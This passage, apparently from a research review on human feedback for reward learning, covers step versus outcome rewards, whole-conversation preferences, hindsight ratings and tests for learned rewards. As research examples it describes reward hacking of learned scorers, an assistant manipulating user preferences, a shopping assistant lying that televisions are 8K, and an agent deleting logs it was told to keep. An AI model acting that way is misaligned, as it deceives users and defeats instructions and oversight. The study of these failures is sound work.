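$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps before the end. With 10,000 outcomes, $\Delta^2=0.2$ and $\eta=0.85$, this is 47 steps. A hundred times as many outcomes would add only 28 more. Generating many answers from the same starting point helps little if their outcomes are correlated.

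Labels partway through restart this count. If every step blurs the signal equally, evenly spaced labels are best for the step that is hardest to judge. Emadi also warns against adding up step scores when one mistake ruins the result. If each step in a 100-step solution has a 99% chance of being correct, 99 steps will be correct on average, but there is only a 37% chance that all of them will be.

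Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for an agent that gathers its own experience. It learns efficiently from outcomes, provided that a single dataset could cover the states and actions of every policy considered. It also works with comparisons of whole episodes. But they construct a two-step task, with a reward that depends on $d$ features, where any learner that sees only outcomes needs exponentially many episodes in $d$. With step rewards, the number grows only as $d^2$. A learner can therefore need step labels even when episodes are short, if the reward is complicated enough.

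### Getting step scores without people

According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), most reinforcement learning for reasoning uses only outcome rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says these rewards are appealing because they require few resources wherever a program can check the answer. Step rewards are easier to exploit if they are wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a model trained directly on a learned step-scorer can exploit the scorer's systematic errors without reasoning any better.

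Some methods use a few human step labels alongside many outcome labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains on a random 20% of PRM800K and includes three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. Others derive step scores from outcomes alone. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which learns an implicit reward for each step from final-answer labels.

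Another common method scores a step by having a model finish the solution from there many times and taking the share of correct answers. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that using these scores as rewards can produce a worse policy. Suppose a solver can choose between two methods, each with two steps. After the first step of method A, the model finishes correctly half the time, but the right second step guarantees success. Method B succeeds 90% of the time whatever the second step. The scores add up to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for A and 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 for B, so the solver learns to use B, although A is better.

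The solution is to reward each step by its advantage, which is the change in the chance of success. If the model's chance of success at the start is 0.7, A earns −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 and B earns 0.2 + 0 = 0.2, so the solver chooses A. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that the exact advantages of any policy, even a poor one, work as step rewards.

*PRO-Step* (2026) notes that step-scoring research still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. The paper studies question answering with a search engine, where a step can be logical but unsupported by the retrieved documents. Judging a step therefore requires those documents as well as the model's text.

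### One reply or the whole conversation

In conversation, a reply that looks good can be the wrong one. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a letter ending their lease. One reply is a polished letter giving a month's notice, and the other asks how much notice the lease requires. A rater who sees only these two replies may well prefer the letter. In the full conversation, the user sends the letter and then learns that the lease requires three months' notice.

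Suppose 70% of leases require one month, a correct letter scores 1, an incorrect one scores −3, and asking first subtracts 0.1 but always leads to a correct letter. Writing the letter immediately scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average, while asking first scores 0.9. A rater who knew these odds could make the right choice from the first reply alone. In practice, raters would have to guess how the user will respond and what the chatbot will do next.

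Shani, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, make this argument for comparing whole conversations. Both conversations in a pair start from the same prompt, and the rater compares them only once they are finished. To work out which replies deserve the credit, their algorithm, MTPO, gives reply $y$ at point $x$ in a conversation the score

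$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(x,y)=\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[P(\text{finished conversation}\succ\pi')\mid x,y\big].$$

This is the chance that a conversation continued from that reply under policy $\pi$ will be preferred to one produced by policy $\pi'$. The full version also penalises drifting too far from the original model. During training, both policies are the current one, so the chatbot learns to produce conversations that are preferred to its own. MTPO needs no numerical reward, so it can handle preferences that no single scale can represent.

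They tested this with a simulated teacher whose student had a preferred way of learning. One version of the teacher learned from comparisons of single replies, where the judge was told to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation. Other versions learned from comparisons of whole conversations. Gemini Ultra, a Google language model, then judged the results:

| Comparison | Smaller model (770 million parameters) | Larger model (3 billion) |
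|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF on conversations preferred to standard RLHF on replies | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO variant on conversations preferred to standard RLHF on replies | 72% | 95% |

Only the first row keeps the general method the same, so it is the fairer test of the feedback format. The gain there was slight for the smaller model and large for the bigger one. Another version of the experiment compared single replies by letting each conversation run to its end before judging it. This did no better overall, perhaps because such judgements become outdated as the chatbot's later behaviour changes. Language models supplied all the preferences, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can judge whole conversations as consistently.

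In a second test, the chatbot played a car dealer trying to get a high price. It scored an average of 58.4 when trained directly on the sale price, and 57.1 when trained only on which of two conversations was better, as calculated from the prices. A single choice per pair of conversations was therefore nearly as useful as the price itself, at least when a program made the choices.

Human raters have to read more when they compare whole conversations. If each conversation lasts ten exchanges, comparing two means reading twenty. Comparing two replies at a random point in a conversation means reading both replies and the earlier exchanges they share, which average four and a half. That is about a third as much reading. A rater who skips the history saves more time but may judge the replies differently.

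Training on whole conversations is now an active field. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model, and the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes several methods that adapt it to conversations and agents.

Uesato and colleagues give a reason to keep judging individual actions. If an assistant learns from a user's overall satisfaction, it can gain by steering the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the user rates each action separately, a later change in the user's preferences doesn't alter the rating of the action that caused it, so training doesn't reward the manipulation. But immediate ratings can still favour a flattering reply over a useful question.

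### Judging an assistant by what happened next

Even a rater who reads the whole conversation has to predict whether the advice will work. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that the assistant can influence this prediction. Let $U(s)$ be the value to the user if the true situation is $s$. An immediate rating reflects the user's belief $b$ after the conversation, while a rating made with hindsight reflects a model $P$ of the world:

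$$V_{\text{immediate}}=\sum_s b(s)\,U(s),\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\sum_s P(s)\,U(s).$$

What the assistant says can change $b$, but it cannot change $P$ if the simulation leaves out the conversation. Suppose a customer needs a television with an 8K screen and the shop has none. Buying a suitable one would be worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. If the assistant claims that one of the televisions is 8K and the customer is 90% convinced, the immediate value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest answer is worth 0, so immediate ratings reward the lie, even though it is worth −1 in hindsight.

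To get hindsight feedback, Liang and colleagues' method simulates the customer's decision and its outcome before asking for a rating. They tested it on shopping, restaurant and course advice. Another language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback. Each type of advice had 10,000 training comparisons. In the shopping task, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction, but the real value of the advice fell below zero. One assistant trained this way falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K screens, while one trained on hindsight feedback correctly said that none did.

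They then tested two trained shopping assistants on 200 people in ten scenarios. Each customer rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement and rated it again:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
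| Customers who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a comparison that ended with the conversation would have missed the difference. However, people who bought nothing learned no more about the products, so their second ratings couldn't show whether the assistant had discouraged them from buying something suitable.

The main results also depend on simulated feedback, which can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that such errors do less harm than a misleading assistant because the assistant can't shape them through its answers. They acknowledge that consequences that unfold over many stages will need more elaborate simulations. A customer can learn within minutes that a television lacks a feature, but the results of career or medical advice may take years to appear.

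### Rating long agent runs

Agents that use computers leave long records of commands, tool results and messages. Suppose someone tells a coding agent at step 2 to keep all customer logs. At step 140 the disk is full, and the agent deletes an old folder of those logs to finish its task. The deletion looks sensible in an excerpt from steps 130 to 150. A rater who reads the whole transcript can tell that it broke the instruction, but only if some step showed what was in the folder. Otherwise the rater may also need access to the files.

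Labelling only the agent's actions but keeping the surrounding events can save work without losing this context. The method for labelling customer-service agents in *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) keeps customers' messages and tool results whenever a rater needs them to interpret an action.

Reading full runs takes a long time. For *Counsel* (2026), people checked errors that an AI judge had flagged in agents' work, with the whole run shown alongside. Each run took about 20 minutes for customer-service tasks and 30 for data-analysis code. If comparing two runs took 40 minutes, 1,000 comparisons would take about 667 hours. At the illustrative rate used earlier, 1,000 answers about two-second robot clips would take 75 minutes. Simply choosing between two runs might be quicker than checking every flagged error, but the rater would still have to read both.

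How much raters agree depends heavily on what they have to decide. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students read the instructions, the full list of actions and the screenshots, then used a checklist to decide whether an agent had completed its task. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students studied failed runs to find the step that caused each failure. The table compares their agreement with that of Uesato and colleagues' annotators. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance, so 0 means agreement no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement.

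| Source | What raters decided | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | First wrong step in a short maths solution | 92% | 0.92 |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Whether an agent completed its task | 89–99% | 0.77–0.88 |
| *LongRCA Bench* | Which role in the system caused the failure | 66% | – |
| *LongRCA Bench* | Exact step that caused the failure | 40% | – |

The maths annotators had only about six steps to check and a reference solution to check them against. Uesato and colleagues had also removed annotators who often disagreed with others, which raises the agreement figure slightly. When they asked raters whether every step was right in solutions with correct final answers, agreement was 87% but kappa was only 0.34. Most of these solutions had no errors, so raters would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance.

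In the long runs, 38% of pairs of raters chose steps more than 20 apart, so a clip covering 20 steps on either side of one rater's choice would leave out the other's in those cases. Such clips are a risky basis for step rewards. The two agent projects used different runs and raters, so comparing them doesn't directly measure how much agreement falls when people judge steps instead of outcomes. Still, a verdict on the whole run looks like the more reliable label, even though the learning system must then infer which steps were responsible.

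Raters in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* also marked the step where the agent first recognised its mistake. If the mistake was at step $t_r$ and the agent recognised it at step $t_e$, an excerpt needs at least $t_e-t_r+1$ steps to show both. Many agents don't recognise their mistakes before the run ends, and in those cases no excerpt can show both.

The same uncertainty about single steps affects reward models for agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that, unlike a step in a proof, an agent's action often isn't clearly right or wrong, so designers have to estimate its quality from how the run turns out. They could do this by repeating the run from the middle, but only if they can restore every file and account to its earlier state, which is easy in a test environment but often impossible once an agent has sent an email.

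### What AI assistance adds and loses

Several projects use AI to reduce how much raters have to read. For *LongRCA Bench*, a language model wrote factual summaries to help raters navigate each run. The model gave no opinion on the cause, and raters had to support their answers with evidence from the original record. That requirement limits the harm if a summary leaves something out. A rater who read only the summary could miss context, like one who watched only a short clip. For example, if the summary included "the agent cleared disk space" but omitted the instruction to keep the logs, the rater could not tell that anything was wrong.

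AI can also draft the labels. *Failure as a Process* (2026) judged purely manual labelling too expensive for its 1,794 coding-agent runs, which had more than 63,000 steps in total. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels with supporting evidence, and two people independently checked each failed run in full and made the final decisions. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.78 to 0.94.

These figures are hard to compare with those from unassisted raters, because both people started from the same draft. Suppose 20% of the drafted labels are wrong and each person independently notices and corrects a quarter of the errors, without changing any correct labels. They will agree on 92.5% of the labels, even though 15% of each person's labels will be wrong. A better test would have some people label the same runs without seeing the draft.

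An AI judge can miss errors altogether. *Counsel* includes only runs in which at least one AI judge flagged an error, so people never reviewed the runs that every judge had passed. Researchers can use such data to measure how often the judges raise false alarms, but not how many bad runs they miss.

*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns an agent's record into an ordered list of steps and puts the same questions about it to people and language models, so that researchers can measure agreement between any two of them. On one set of runs, two models agreed 91% of the time. Agreement falls when the labels are more detailed. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three models labelled 523 passages from agents' runs and all chose the same action and sub-action for 330 of them (63%). Even high agreement between models doesn't show that the labels are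 correct, since both models may have overlooked the same instruction.

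## Choosing a format and testing the choice

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong if they all lack the fact that determines whether an action was good. A designer should therefore work out what raters need to know before estimating what their time costs. The seven-step procedure proposed here follows that order. Researchers have studied most of the steps separately, but nobody has tested the whole sequence.

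1. List the facts that could change whether an action is good. People who do the job can supply most of them. For the robot nurse, the list starts with the earlier dose.
2. Find out when each fact becomes visible and how long it matters. The chart appears at step 3 and matters until step 40, when the robot can give the pill.
3. Set the shortest window that covers both moments, or supply the fact in a caption. The nurse needs 38 steps starting at step 3. If a fact never appears on screen, no window is long enough.
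4. Time a pilot with real raters.
5. Set the budget by dividing the available hours among the formats.
6. Test the answers, the learned reward and the trained policy.
7. Revise the list and the format, then test again.

A pilot needs at least two clip lengths to estimate $k$ and $c$ in the cost formula. If raters average 4.5 seconds on 2-second clips and 62.5 seconds on 60-second ones, the extra 58 seconds of behaviour add 58 seconds of work, so $k$ is 1 and $c$ is 2.5 seconds. Question order also matters, because people speed up with practice. *Beyond Labels* (2026) describes a timing study in which 101 people answered 25 questions of each of two types, with the order reversed for some of them. A pilot should also record how often raters can't choose.

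### What an hour buys for the robot nurse

Suppose the nurse takes one step per second and the pilot confirms the illustrative values of $c$ and $k$. An hour of rating then buys:

| What each clip shows | Time per answer | Answers per hour | Can tell reward A from reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 4.5 s | 800 | No |
| 2 seconds, with a caption | 6.5 s | 554 | Yes |
| 38 seconds, from step 3 | 40.5 s | 89 | Yes |
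| The whole episode | 62.5 s | 58 | Yes |

The plain 2-second clip gives the most answers, but none of them helps to separate the two rewards, because the rater hasn't seen the chart. The rate in the caption row is based on one caption, such as "Both patients have already had a pill today", that covers both clips and takes two seconds to read. If each clip needs its own caption, the rate falls to 424 an hour.

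Telling A from B takes only a few answers in any format that shows or states the earlier dose. With the caption above, raters prefer the clip with a pill 5% of the time under A and 95% under B, so two matching answers give odds of about 400 to 1. The hourly rates matter because a real task requires many such distinctions, but these rates don't show whether a window should be longer than the minimum. Assmus and colleagues found that the best segment length rises with the viewing budget, so a designer with many hours may want more than 38 steps.

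These figures make the captioned clip the obvious choice if the designer already knows every fact that matters. Suppose one patient in 50 is allergic to the pill and wears a red wristband visible only at step 1. Nobody thought to mention allergies in the caption, and even the 38-second window starts too late to show the wristband.

This is a reason to spend part of the budget on whole episodes. A designer with ten hours could collect about 4,430 captioned answers in eight and 115 whole-episode answers in the other two. Those 115 answers cover 230 episodes, which gives a 99% chance of including at least one allergic patient. For a fact that affects one patient in 500, the chance is only 37%. The robot also has to give that patient a pill, and the rater has to notice the wristband. Asking raters for a reason takes longer, but a written reason can reveal a missing fact when a choice alone would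 not.

### The lead-up test

One way to check whether short clips are missing context is to have a rater judge two of them, watch what led up to each, and then judge them again. If many judgments change, the clips probably left out something important. This test is proposed here, although researchers have used similar comparisons for other purposes.

People also change their minds without learning anything new. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They chose the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports the same kind of inconsistency in two widely used datasets, where the same annotator sometimes gave closely similar items very different scores.

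The test therefore needs a control group of pairs that raters see again with nothing added. Suppose raters change 21% of their answers on plain repeats, as Lyu and colleagues' raters did, and 35% after seeing the lead-up. The estimated effect of the context is then 14 percentage points. With 100 pairs in each group, its standard error is about 6 points, so a much smaller effect could go unnoticed. For the nurse, with a 2-second clip followed by the full 38-second window, both groups together would take about 90 minutes.

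Counting changed answers can fail when the context matters most. Raters of the nurse's short clips are guessing. If they guess afresh on a plain repeat, half their answers change, the same share as after they see the chart. So the designer should also check how often different raters agree. When one clip includes a pill and the other doesn't, two raters who haven't seen the chart agree 50% of the time. If A is correct, two who have seen it agree 68% of the time on average.

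*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) compared judgements of chatbot answers to vague questions, made with and without context. Whether coffee is good for someone, for example, depends on whether they have high blood pressure. Across 2,700 human ratings, agreement was about 3 to 5 percentage points higher with context. Context could also reverse which of two models came out ahead. However, raters with context also had to check each answer against a list of requirements before choosing, so the list may explain part of the increase in agreement.

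Malaviya and colleagues assigned each rater to a single setting. Raters therefore had no earlier answer to remember and couldn't guess that the researchers expected them to change it, but differences between people add noise. Liang and colleagues removed that noise by having the same customers rate an assistant before and after learning the outcome.

The extra footage should stop where the judged clip begins, because seeing the outcome can bias the rating. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes *outcome bias*, the tendency to rate the same decision as worse when it happens to turn out badly. Likewise, a rater who sees a patient recover after a reckless dose may approve of the dose. A separate test, with footage from after the clip, is needed to check whether missing consequences affect the ratings.

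The lead-up test can't detect facts missing from the lead-up, such as a record in the hospital's database. It also covers only the pairs in the sample. If none of them includes a patient with an earlier dose, the chart will seem to matter less than it does.

### The ranking test

Even if raters have enough context, the reward model may learn the wrong reward from their answers. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a separate reward model can be evaluated before anyone trains a policy on it. The designer can have raters compare whole episodes held out of training, then check whether the learned reward ranks those episodes in the same order.

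This is an established test. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure the match with the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*:

$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}} .$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the raters rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the raters. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Without ties, it is twice the share of pairs ranked in the same order, minus one.

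In the driving example, a successful trip earns 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes the other 10% averages 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, while most people would choose the parked car. The reward's ranking matches people's on the other five pairs, which gives a coefficient of 0.67, but the one mismatch could lead to a dangerous driver.

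In the nurse example, a model trained on short clips scored the pill +1 for everyone, although it was worth +2 to undosed patients and −2 to dosed ones. Its coefficient is only 0.46 on whole episodes with error-free raters and a robot that gives pills at random. If only one patient in 100 had already been dosed, the coefficient would be about 0.98, but the model would still recommend every double dose. The test set should therefore include rare cases far more often than they occur in practice.

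Muslimani and colleagues likewise recommend varied episodes, and collected theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In a small grid game, coefficients from 12 episodes correlated strongly with those from 1,200. They also asked 11 practitioners to choose one reward function from each pair they were shown. The practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the formulas and 93% when they also saw the coefficients. A program supplied the expert's ranking in this study, so the ranking contained no human error.

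Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) needed more data when they used the coefficient in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* to predict which rewards would train better drivers in the racing game. Its predictions were clearly better than guessing only with about 100 preferences, but their own runs collected at most 40. An AI model supplied these preferences.

Even a perfect reward will have a coefficient below 1 if the raters make mistakes. When ten people familiar with the racing game compared trained agents, they agreed 78.5% of the time. If each rater independently picks the better run with the same probability, that probability is about 0.88. A perfect reward would then match about 88% of single answers, for a coefficient of about 0.76. A designer should compare the measured coefficient with a ceiling estimated this way.

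The coefficient can also be used to compare methods. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports it for rewards learned by five methods on three simulated robots. The paper's own method scored highest on two robots but fourth on the third, at 0.60 against 0.88 for the best. The comparison used the robots' built-in rewards and episodes from training, so it doesn't show how well the learned rewards would match people's rankings of new episodes.

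A high score on this test can still be misleading. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three robot tasks. Policies trained on the learned rewards often failed:

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
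|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the recorded episodes of the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient from the front. The model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the head. New comparisons from the same kind of episode couldn't expose the mistake.

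Tien and colleagues also hid the food from the reward model while the simulated rater could still judge where it went. Success in a feeding experiment fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded even though the robot couldn't observe the food either. As with a memoryless model of the nurse, the raters' answers contained the necessary information, but the reward model lacked the input to use it.

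### The retraining test

The most direct test is to learn a reward from each format with the same number of rater hours, freeze both rewards, train a new policy from scratch on each, and have raters judge the policies' full runs. Researchers already evaluate learned rewards by training new policies on them.

The policy has to be new because the original one learned alongside the reward, while raters corrected errors as they appeared. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, demonstrated the problem with a simulated running robot. When they trained the original policy for longer between rounds of comparisons, it performed better, but new policies trained on the finished reward performed worse. They suspected that most of the comparisons showed skilled running, which made the reward less useful for training a policy that could not yet run.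 A program made the comparisons in place of human raters, and the effect did not clearly appear in their small grid tasks.

More recent work on language models also finds that accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is an unreliable guide to training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) partly explain why in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. An error in scoring an answer that the model being trained almost never gives has little effect. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help, because it stops the model from settling on that answer. Their accuracy measures, which account for how harmful each error is, usually predicted the trained model's performance better, but the correlation could still be weak.

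*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared AI judges that reasoned before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately trained better writers, as rated by a third AI model trained on Reddit votes. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. A limited follow-up with a different model was inconclusive.

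The length of training can change the result. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, the writer's rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues successfully retrained policies on their repaired rewards with new random seeds. Longer training did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance eventually declined in the insulin task. Raters should therefore see runs from several points in training, including some beyond the planned end.

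If the new policy behaves badly, the learning algorithm may be at fault instead of the reward. Tien and colleagues tested for this by comparing the learned reward's scores for the failed policy and for one known to be good. In the reaching task, the good policy scored 3 and the failed one, which had learned to spin its arm, scored 45, so the algorithm had optimised the reward it was given and the reward was wrong.

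Retraining takes longer than the other tests. Ma and colleagues report that a full training run for a top racing agent takes about ten days. Muslimani and colleagues warn that a designer who keeps adjusting a reward in response to results may end up with one that works only for that algorithm and environment. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If raters watch 115 full runs and see no harmful dose, the true share of runs with one could still be as high as 2.6%, at 95% confidence. If the recording doesn't show an earlier dose, raters may approve of a policy that harms patients.

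### What to change when a test fails

The pattern of results helps to locate the fault:

| Result | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The lead-up changes raters' answers more than plain repeats do | The clips leave out a fact | Add a caption or lengthen the window |
| The lead-up has little effect, but the reward ranks whole episodes badly | The reward model lacks memory or an input, or has too few answers | Give the model the missing input, or collect more answers |
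| The reward ranks episodes well, but scores a bad new policy above a good one | The policy behaves in ways that raters haven't judged | Collect comparisons that include the new policy's runs |
| The new policy is bad, and the reward scores it below a good one | The learning algorithm failed | Fix the training and keep the format |
| Raters' reasons mention a fact that isn't on the list | The list is incomplete | Add the fact and choose the window again |

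More than one cause can be present. If raters mention the wristband when explaining their judgments of whole episodes, the designer can add allergies to the caption, but the reward model needs that information too. Old answers about short clips are still usable only if the designer can establish what the rater knew about the patient.
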